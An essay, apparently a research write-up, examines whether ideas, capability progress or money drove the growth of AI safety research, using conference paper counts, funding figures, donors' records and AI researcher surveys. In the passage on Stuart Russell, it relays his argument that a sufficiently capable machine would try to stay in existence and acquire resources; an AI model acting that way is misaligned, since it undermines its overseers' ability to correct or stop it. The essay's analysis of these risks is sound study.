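| 2019 | | | | 9 (0.3%) |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | about 50 | | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2021 | | under 100 | | 31 (0.7%) |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (November) | about 300 | | 48 (1.0%) |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | | | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | | | $111m | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | | about 600 | about $570m | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | | | about $1.85bn (expected) | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

Spending on AI safety had already doubled in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory in March 2016. AI Impacts attributes the growth of smaller technical projects in 2016 to grants that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, awarded in 2015, so the match can't have caused those grants. They came after both the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of 2014, so their date is equally compatible with capability progress and with ideas as the cause.

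Many new AI safety organisations were founded between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Half of the 18 entries on McAleese's 2022 list date from 2021 or 2022, and he published the list two months before ChatGPT came out. The list somewhat exaggerates the increase because it omits groups that had closed by 2022. Still, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety all existed before ChatGPT's release. Writing about alignment had also increased sharply by then. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a study in which new preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. GPT-3 may have contributed to this growth, but so may the donors and arguments that were already influencing the field.

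Safety's share of papers at the big conferences grew mostly after ChatGPT's release. Researchers submit papers six or seven months before these conferences meet, so they submitted the 2023 papers between September 2022 and May 2023, when few had had time to react to ChatGPT. They submitted the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024. Safety's share nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024, about when we would expect projects begun in the months after ChatGPT to appear.

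### Safety's share of AI research

The boom in AI research as a whole during these years does not fully explain safety's growth, because safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

ETO's broader count also shows safety's share of AI research growing, but far more slowly. According to *The state of global AI research*, safety articles increased by 315% between 2017 and 2022, while all AI articles increased by 121%, so safety's share grew about 1.9-fold (4.15/2.21). ETO's overall figure of 2% for safety's share doesn't show this rise because it pools six years. The figure was still about 2% in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023.

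The result also depends on the comparison. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that articles on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. The periods don't match exactly, but broadly defined safety research seems to have grown faster than AI research as a whole and slower than research on large language models, which cause most of the current worry. Headcounts also suggest that safety may not have kept pace. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between McAleese's counts of 2022 and 2025, while OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

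The rise in safety's share of AI research rules out the simplest version of the progress explanation, that safety grew only because the whole field did. More capable systems may still have led researchers to choose safety over other topics. Researchers could have made that choice without being worried about AI, since language models gave them something to experiment on. Among the conference papers, 457 are about training models to behave as intended, 286 are about red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and 199 are about safeguards. Companies that sell chatbots want all three for ordinary commercial reasons.

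The conference data also bear on the money explanation. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, either through author affiliations or in the acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one. About 85% of the increase came from papers with no such link. The method misses perhaps 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to change this result. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers over the whole period, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder, so it dominated charitable support for the linked papers, whose share of the field was shrinking. Donors may still have helped the other researchers indirectly by paying for early work that gave them methods and problems to take up, which acknowledgements would not show.

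### How definitions move the turning point

At the three conferences, safety's share grew by about 16% a year from 2020 to 2022 and by about 72% a year from 2022 to 2026. Anyone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the field took off in 2023 or 2024 and would probably attribute this to chatbots.

Under ETO's definition, the growth starts earlier. A rise of 315% in five years is about 33% a year, and all of it came in or before 2022. ETO reports an especially big jump in 2023, but the field was already growing fast. Much of the earlier growth may have had little to do with fears about advanced AI, because the definition includes fairness and explainability. The broad definition can also make recent growth look modest. ETO's *AI safety* page shows American safety articles rising by only 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the conference count, for all countries, went from 9 to 370.

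Part of the apparent growth from almost nothing also comes from the field's move from books, reports and web forums into venues this method covers. *A genealogy of AI safety* sorts the field's history into events and finds that philosophical foundations and strategy made up 67% of them from 2005 to 2013 but 6% from 2024 to 2026. Machine learning conferences rarely publish work on these topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 27 are about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, and 8 are about strategy and forecasting.

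The choice of denominator can have a larger effect than any of this. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) as safety and reliability research. That is 12%, six times ETO's share, but the category includes reliability and the total leaves out most AI research.

Headcounts and paper counts also cover largely different people. Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's technical headcount doubled while the number of conference papers rose 15-fold. A professor with many research interests who writes one paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) adds to the paper count but not to the headcount. The headcount is therefore the better measure of whether donors built a profession, and the paper count of whether mainstream scientists took up the subject.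 The paper count's later turning point suggests they did so years after the profession had begun to form.

### Why rising lines match

Even perfect yearly figures for donations, AI capabilities and safety researchers from 2010 to 2026 would be almost no help in working out what caused AI safety to grow. All three would rise, so each pair would be highly correlated whether or not one caused the other.

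The British statistician Udny Yule explained the problem in 1926, in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations Between Time-Series?* He compared the share of English and Welsh marriages that took place in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911 with the death rate over the same years. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, though nobody thinks that church weddings cause deaths.

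Correlation measures whether two series are above or below their own averages at the same times. A steadily rising series is below its average in the early years and above it in the later ones, so any two such series will be correlated. If both series simply rise, seventeen years of figures are closer to one piece of evidence than to seventeen.

Series without a steady trend can mislead in the same way. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A standard statistical test should have found a relationship in about 5% of the pairs by chance, but it found one in roughly three quarters. Random steps accumulate, so each series drifts away from its starting point and stays away for a long time, and two drifting series often seem to move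 together.

One remedy is to compare growth rates, to see whether one series grew unusually fast in the years when the other did. In the conference data from 2019 to 2025, the yearly number of safety papers and the yearly number of all other papers have a correlation of 0.95, the same as Yule's weddings and deaths, but the correlation between their yearly growth rates is 0.45. With only six yearly changes, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so 0.45 is compatible with no relationship. Using safety's share of all papers helps in a similar way, because dividing by all papers removes whatever was raising both counts.

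Neither remedy deals with confounders, since a startling new AI system could speed up both donations and papers in the same year. Growth rates are also erratic when counts are small. Safety papers nearly tripled in 2020, but the increase was only 17 papers, so classifying a few borderline papers differently could change the rate a great deal.

There are too few funding figures for even this modest test. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026 if it reaches the $1 billion it expects. Over the same two years, annual growth in safety's share of conference papers slowed from 46% to 37%. Two yearly changes can't show that money doesn't produce papers, and most of the research that the new grants pay for has not had time to appear.

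### Delays and expectations

A grant often pays for work over the following three years. AI Impacts assumed that researchers spent none of their 2015 Future of Life Institute grants that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Research would therefore start to grow later than grants, even if all the money was used as donors intended.

No single time lag would line up the two charts, because funders take such different amounts of time to decide on grants. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. The main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, closed to applicants in April, and the fund published its recommendations at the end of September. Some willing donors may wait even longer. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who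 hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years, most of it held up by a shortage of people able to vet projects. The post also advertises jobs for such people at Coefficient Giving, which is a reason to stress the shortage.

Training people takes longest. A student who decided on a doctorate because of ChatGPT would typically have started in autumn 2023 and, in Britain, would finish around 2027. People who completed doctorates in 2024 mostly chose their subject around 2020, when GPT-3 was new. Students publish before they finish, but the jump in conference papers in 2024 came too soon for newly trained specialists to have written many of the extra papers. Established researchers and students changing topic are a more likely source, which fits the large number of papers with no link to a safety organisation.

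Unlike delays, expectations can make an effect appear before its cause. People pile up sandbags before a flood, so a record of dates alone would show the sandbags first. Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for its rapid increase in 2026. One is that AI has advanced quickly and very powerful systems may be only a few years away. The other is that it expects a lot of money from new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well. Some of its current grants are therefore a response to donations that nobody has made yet.

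The same difficulty affects the field's early years. Donors in 2015 paid for research on machines that did not exist, so on a chart their money comes before the progress that was supposed to justify it. Progress may still have played a part in their decision, since they may have been extrapolating from what deep learning could already do, but the belief that such machines would be dangerous came from the arguments. Dates can rule out ChatGPT as a reason for the founding of Redwood Research in 2021, because hardly anyone saw that product coming. They can't rule out the expectation that AI would soon become much more capable, which many people in the field had held for years.

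## Evidence from donors' own records

A few early donors explained at the time why they gave to AI safety or refused to. The fullest records concern Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later argued for AI safety inside Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn came across the case for AI risk around 2009 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky was then writing. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he said the argument about recursive self-improvement, the process behind I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", persuaded him.

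Tallinn was remembering events from nine years earlier, but an older record supports his account. In May 2011 Karnofsky phoned him to ask whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations, and the two argued by email into June. In the transcript, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn puts the chance of people dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He compares himself to someone with a terminal disease, who wants a cure and doesn't care whether the research has commercial by-products. To show that intelligence is dangerous, he cites what humans have done to the planet over the past hundred thousand years, including the species they wiped out by accident, rather than anything a computer had done. Deep learning's breakthrough was still a year away, so his case is good evidence that the ideas could win over a donor without impressive AI.

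On the call, Karnofsky remained sceptical of the same ideas, as did Dario Amodei, who also took part and is now chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei doubted that the Institute's distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever people eventually built.

Trust also played a part. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the Institute's research, but he had programmed computers for most of his life and vouched for the staff's intelligence. Other people, in turn, relied on him. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with Tallinn, had heard the arguments about extinction many times. By Tallinn's account, Price began to take them seriously only when someone with a practical reputation in software did.

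### Elon Musk

Musk gave several reasons for his concern within about seven months. He had invested in the AI companies Vicarious and DeepMind, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. That June he told CNBC, in an interview transcribed in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, that he had invested mainly to keep an eye on AI, because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. In August he praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

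In November, Elon Musk posted a comment on the website Edge and later deleted it. According to Dataconomy's *Tesla Motors and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk expresses concern*, he wrote that AI was advancing incredibly fast and that he had raised the issue only in recent months. He added that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was moving.

In January 2015 Musk attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico and then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. This time he credited the experts. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Robohub's reprint of the announcement, quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

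Advocates of the ideas explanation can quote Musk's August remarks, and advocates of the progress explanation can quote his November ones. The order of events helps a little in deciding between them. *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, after the CNBC interview, so the book probably strengthened a worry he already had. The January statement is weaker evidence of what first moved him, because it was publicity for the gift and Musk was by then an adviser to CSER, as CSER (2015) noted. The November comment is the best evidence for progress, since he had no grant to promote. If Musk was right that outsiders could not see how fast DeepMind was moving, then progress influenced him before most people knew about it, and comparing the date of his gift with famous AI milestones would make the gift look too early for progress to explain.

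Musk's gift was nearly six times what AI Impacts estimated the whole field had spent in 2014. But by May 2016, according to Karnofsky, Musk was concentrating his time and a good deal of funding on OpenAI, whose backers had committed $1 billion. OpenAI presented itself as a safer way to develop AI, and it later made ChatGPT. Worry about AI therefore helped pay for AI progress, an effect missing from the simple diagram of ideas, progress, money and researchers.

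### Holden Karnofsky's refusal

Karnofsky first heard the arguments in 2007, about eight years before he recommended a grant. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he accepted that AI carried enormous risks and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donor's money. Replying to readers, he complained that most arguments for giving to prevent extinction would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the time or the project.

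In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted in May 2012, Karnofsky set out three main objections to the Institute's case:

- A very powerful machine would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had tried to give it good goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design.
- The Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. He thought advanced AI could work in the same way, and that this would be much safer than a machine that acted on its own conclusions.
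- The Institute's theory applied only to one rather specific future. He thought it more than 90% likely that the theory would turn out to be irrelevant.

He also doubted the organisation. It had few achievements and few endorsements from impressive people, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money. But in the same post he called preventing human extinction a fairly promising area for philanthropy, so someone who had only a list of his grants would have wrongly concluded that he rejected the whole subject.

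### What changed his mind

By 2016 Open Philanthropy was making AI risk a major priority. That September, Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a summary of how his views had changed. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives a much longer account. Karnofsky gave most weight to what he had learned about experts.

He had assumed that any important topic has qualified experts, and that if they ignored the Institute, they probably had strong arguments against it. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He began to suspect that their colleagues had no such arguments, and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. By June 2014 his best guess was that useful work was being neglected without good reason.

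Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication and found its message clearer than the Institute's but very similar, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. When it appeared, it attracted a lot of praise instead. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found none of the critics' arguments compelling, and saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he had made himself. The Puerto Rico conference then convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom.

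Ideas only partly explain why Karnofsky changed his mind. The main arguments in 2014 were much like those he had found unconvincing in 2012, and the new evidence was how other people responded to them. He could not tell why they responded that way. The book came out two years after deep learning's breakthrough, and researchers who had just seen their own field advance quickly may have been more willing to consider where it was heading. If so, progress influenced Karnofsky through the experts he was watching, although he credited the book's reception.

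He also directly credited progress in AI, as a lesser factor. He had learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Reinforcement learning made it look easier to build a useful agent than a useful tool. Both methods also produced systems whose reasoning was hard to inspect, whereas his argument for tools had assumed that people could check how a machine reached its conclusions. Supporters of the Institute had disputed that argument with him since at least 2011 without success. Progress made their case more convincing to him, and neither the progress nor their case would have had the same effect on him alone.

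### How soon, and how much priority

Capability progress had a larger role in how urgent Karnofsky thought the problem was. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He based this partly on recent results. On a standard image-recognition test, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human, and AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol. He was most impressed that one general method seemed to work on so many problems.

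He then said that without the forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but with a lower priority. Of all the records, this comes closest to a donor's own estimate of the effect of capability progress. It suggests that the arguments and the experts' reaction made AI risk a focus area, and that progress raised its priority.

His reasoning elsewhere makes that division less certain. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explains that Open Philanthropy judged causes by how important they were, how neglected they were and whether money could achieve anything. His biggest doubt about AI had long been whether money could help, because he thought advanced AI would work so differently from the systems of the day that early safety research would be useless. The 20-year forecast weakened that doubt, as did talks with researchers,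 which convinced him that some work was worth doing however long advanced AI took. His estimate is right if the talks alone would have persuaded him to fund the field, but otherwise progress may have decided whether he funded it at all.

Even then he was responding to a forecast, since he thought the AI systems of 2016 did not pose these risks. Donors can be fully persuaded well before they give much money. He found few projects ready for large grants, so his main commitment that year was senior staff time.

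### The part played by friends

The effects of arguments and progress on Karnofsky are hard to separate, partly because he learned about both from the same people. For the 20-year forecast, he gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, whose answers he considered off-the-cuff. He relied more on Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three researchers he called close friends. Amodei had shared his scepticism on the 2011 call and had commented on a draft of the 2012 criticism. By 2016 he was helping Karnofsky judge how far deep learning might go.

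Karnofsky's opinion of effective altruists had also improved, so he had come to expect that they had thought their arguments through. He lived with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute before joining Open Philanthropy. He thought his changing social circle had affected him only slightly.

Karnofsky recognised the danger of an echo chamber and tried to reduce it. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well for conversations, seeking out sceptics, and 25 agreed. It found fewer strong critics than Karnofsky had expected. But a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the subject. The conversations are therefore stronger evidence that Karnofsky looked for objections than that few existed.

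The donors also influenced one another. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, according to the physicist Steve Hsu in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*. The institute held the conference that preceded Musk's gift and helped convince Karnofsky. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from 2016, credits the institute with partly winning him over. Open Philanthropy then joined Musk in funding the institute's research grants, although Musk's gift could have deterred Karnofsky, who wondered for a time whether the cause still needed him. The three donors are therefore not independent tests of what persuades rich people, because an institution that Tallinn helped create, after the arguments had persuaded him, supplied some of the evidence that moved the other two.

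### Wealth from AI

AI progress can also raise donations by enriching people who already care about safety. Hsu describes Tallinn as an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. When such stakes rise in value, a donor has more to spend, even if their opinions stay the same.

Anthropic's founders show how large this effect can be. In late October 2026, they held about $99 billion of the company's stock at the latest private price, so their pledge to give away 80% was worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the price of the November share offering, it was worth $112 billion. The pledged percentage hadn't changed, so the extra $30 billion or so came from the higher share price.

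Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, values them at about $74 billion at the closing price of November 23. The share price had risen $4.64 from the offering price five days earlier, adding about $3.9 billion to the fund's value. By comparison, the expected giving to AI safety in Manifund's table of funders totals about $1.85 billion for 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund* (2026), the fund may receive another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's valuation rises by half above a set baseline, if the board agrees. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that employees who donate can have the company add up to three times as much.

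Very little of this is money for AI safety yet. The fund has broader purposes, and Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable". The founders have not said when they will give or to whom, which leaves AI safety groups uncertain, according to Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026). Many founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express. However, that movement also supports other causes.

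Coefficient Giving's plans are more definite. It expects its commitments to rise from $351 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026, partly to prepare organisations for such new donations. It is therefore responding to capability progress both because progress is a sign of danger and because it is a source of money from other donors.

These donations depend on both wealth and ideas. A donor with wealth *W* who gives a share *s* of it to AI safety gives *sW*. If AI progress doubles *W*, the gift doubles, but only if *s* is above zero. Someone who made a fortune from AI and saw no danger in it would give nothing, however rich they became. If donors settle on *s* early and *W* then grows, year-by-year figures will make progress look like the cause of all the growth in giving, even though the arguments are why the money goes to AI safety and not to museums.

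Share prices can also rise for reasons other than capability progress, such as lower interest rates, weaker competitors or a fashion among investors. If AI shares crashed while the systems kept improving, concern about AI safety might grow while the money to fund it ran out.

### What the records leave out

The early donors show that people could be persuaded without impressive AI, but the field they funded was very small. Five years after Tallinn encountered the arguments, organisations working on the problem were together spending $1.75 million a year, about a two-hundredth of what Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. Tallinn's case can help explain how the field began, but it doesn't show that ideas alone could have made the field large.

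Karnofsky's records have a different gap, because his essays explain his own reasoning but not that of Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. He was advising them on the use of their fortune, and they could have refused. Tuna followed the debate early, since she commented on a draft of the 2012 criticism. The couple may have shared Karnofsky's reasons or simply trusted him.

He also wrote his 2016 account after the decision, when he had grants to justify, but an email he sent to Tallinn in May 2011, years before he had any AI grants to defend, makes it more believable. In the email he said that two things could change his view: a convincing argument on the substance, or a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. What he got in 2014 and 2015 was evidence of the second kind, though it fell short of a consensus. His 2012 post fits the later account less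 well. In 2016 he recalled the lack of expert support as the most important point against the Institute in his early years of scepticism, but the post gives it only a few paragraphs in a list of complaints about the organisation, and spends many pages on the three objections to the Institute's reasoning. Without the email, the post would suggest that he later exaggerated the importance of experts to explain his change of mind.

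He wrote that his forecast rested on many undocumented conversations and that he did not expect his essay to convince outsiders. Nobody can now check whether a vivid demonstration or a friend's remark influenced him more than the reasons he listed.

Other donors left even less evidence of why they gave. In 2012 supporters of the Singularity Institute pointed Karnofsky to two prominent backers, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he found no public statement in which either endorsed its specific views. He suspected they supported it because they liked its annual conference or ambitious technology in general. If he was right, part of the Institute's early support was not a response to its arguments about danger.

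The largest gap in these records is the people who heard the case and gave nothing. Karnofsky's refusal is on record only because readers kept asking GiveWell about the Institute and GiveWell routinely published its reasons. Most rich people who turn down a charity don't publish theirs. The surviving documents would look much the same whether the arguments had persuaded half of the wealthy people who heard them or one in a hundred, so we cannot tell from them how persuasive the arguments were before AI became impressive.

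## Evidence from researchers' accounts and surveys

Donors can pay for AI safety research, but scientists decide whether to do it and whether to respect colleagues who do. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the best-known AI scientists to have warned of catastrophe, and Hinton and Bengio have described what changed their minds. Famous scientists may be atypical, so surveys of ordinary AI researchers are a useful check on their accounts, as are studies that presented people with the arguments and recorded their responses.

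### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Hinton knew about the fear of human extinction long before he left Google in May 2023. He told Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* that he had "always kind of ignored" it. He said he changed his mind because of PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny.

In other interviews Hinton credited a broader realisation. For about 50 years he had assumed that computers would learn better if they worked more like brains, but he told PBS that he suddenly saw that digital systems might already be learning better than brains do. Fortune (2023) reported that one of his reasons was that he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, even though the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT has at most a trillion.

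Both accounts credit AI progress, but the second also includes an argument that a system that knows more with fewer connections may have a better way of learning. That argument is about how capable machines can become, while the AI safety literature was mostly about why capable machines would be dangerous. Hinton spent little time on the danger, telling Lazarus that if AI was a better form of intelligence, "it'll replace us". He may have absorbed the step from better intelligence to replacement from the arguments he had ignored, or found it obvious.

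The date of Geoffrey Hinton's resignation is a poor guide to when he changed his mind. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving.

Bengio, who like Hinton has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, gave a fuller account of how his views had changed in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication, and says he understood its argument about machines that do something other than what people intend. The book made him more aware of the risk but did not change his work. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably be so unlike existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. Much the same doubt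 about safeguards had held Karnofsky back.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Over the winter and spring he grew more worried, signed a public letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and read more of the AI safety literature. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

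Bengio encountered the argument in both 2019 and 2023, and the largest difference between the two dates was what AI could do. His case is therefore strong evidence for capability progress as a cause. But progress first changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He formed his view about control afterwards, from reading others' existing work. Without that work, ChatGPT might only have led him to expect human-level AI sooner.

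Memory and retelling can blur the order of such events. TIME described Bengio's initial reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", whereas he recalls looking for its failures first. He wrote only months later, which makes his account more reliable than most, but he was also explaining a position he had already defended in public.

Russell published a short, more theoretical argument for a similar conclusion earlier, in 2014, without referring to any particular AI system. He considered a world whose state depends on *n* variables and a machine whose goal depends on only *k* of them. A machine that pursues this goal well will often push the other variables to extreme values, because the goal places no limits on them. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. For example, a machine told only to raise a factory's output might poison the river beside it. Russell added that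 a sufficiently capable machine would try to stay in existence and acquire resources, since both would help it finish its task.

This argument would have been just as sound, or unsound, in 1990, so Russell is the best evidence among the three men that ideas could influence a leading scientist. But he wrote it two years after the deep learning breakthrough, and we can't tell from the argument itself why he took up the subject when he did.

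In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and heads of other top AI companies, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Fortune (2023) described the signatories as calling for urgent regulation, although the statement does not mention regulation. People could sign it for very different reasons, because it gave none and proposed no policy. The signatures are good evidence that the concern had become acceptable at the top of the field, but they don't show why.

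### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine*, Toronto Life's profile of Hinton, credits him with changing expert opinion. It reports that before he spoke out, few AI experts paid serious attention to the idea that machines would become extremely harmful any time soon. Surveys suggest that many had been worried in private. In the summer of 2022, 48% of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The profile may still be right that few took the idea of imminent harm seriously, since most of them expected such AI to be decades away.

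That figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), part of a series that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts first ran the survey in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. Human-level AI here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Responses (rate) | Want more safety research | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Even chance of human-level AI by |
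|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 (above 15%) | 49% | 5% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | 69% | 5% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 70% | 5% | 2047 |

Researchers' support for more safety research rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, while their forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but support rose by only one point. If shorter forecasts made researchers favour safety work, support should have risen more when the forecasts shortened.

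Progress could still have contributed to the earlier rise. Because the forecast date held steady, the expected wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022. Researchers had also noticed advances in language. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecasting AI Progress* that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. The arguments were also spreading during those years, and donors were paying for workshops and research.

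The flat result after ChatGPT is also hard to interpret because AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to how much it currently does. By October 2023 the subject was getting far more attention than a year before. A researcher who wanted the same amount of safety work in both years might therefore have answered "more" in 2022 and "about the same" in 2023. Support could have grown even though the result stayed at about 70%.

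The question also covers much research that has little to do with extinction. AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, and its examples included making algorithms easier for people to understand and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. A respondent could want much more of such research while dismissing the idea of a machine takeover. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

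Answers to more direct questions give no sign that ChatGPT frightened the typical researcher. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the average estimate fell from 14% to 9%. When asked specifically about extinction or permanent disempowerment, respondents gave an average answer of about 16% in both years. AI Impacts also showed respondents Russell's argument, and the share who called the problem very important or among the most important in the field was 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023.

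But a field can grow without the typical scientist changing their mind. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for about 20,000 recent authors. If one in a hundred of them had switched to safety research because of ChatGPT, the field would have gained 200 people, a third of the technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025. Among the 1,329 people who answered the question about priorities, the same share would be about 13 people, too few to notice.

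Safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024, while researchers' opinions stayed flat. This may be because most researchers already approved of safety work before ChatGPT, so better language models, money or jobs could have drawn some of them into it without making many researchers more worried.

### Who answered the surveys

About five in six of the researchers invited in 2022 and 2023 did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would exaggerate the worry. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds that the 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of people who answered one question reached the end. She adds that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. She is defending her own survey, but the last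 comparison is persuasive, because people who have barely thought about the risk are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a different bias, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

Small changes in wording also have large effects. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Comparisons between survey years are more reliable than any single figure, if the questions stay the same.

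However, the surveys sampled different groups of researchers. The 2023 survey covered authors from six publication venues, up from two in 2016 and 2022. This probably had little effect on the comparison, because authors from the original two venues gave very similar answers to the rest. Turnover is a bigger problem, because machine learning grew so fast after 2016 that many of those surveyed in 2022 had probably not yet published anything when the first survey took place. Support for safety research could have risen by 20 points because new people joined the field, even if nobody changed their mind.

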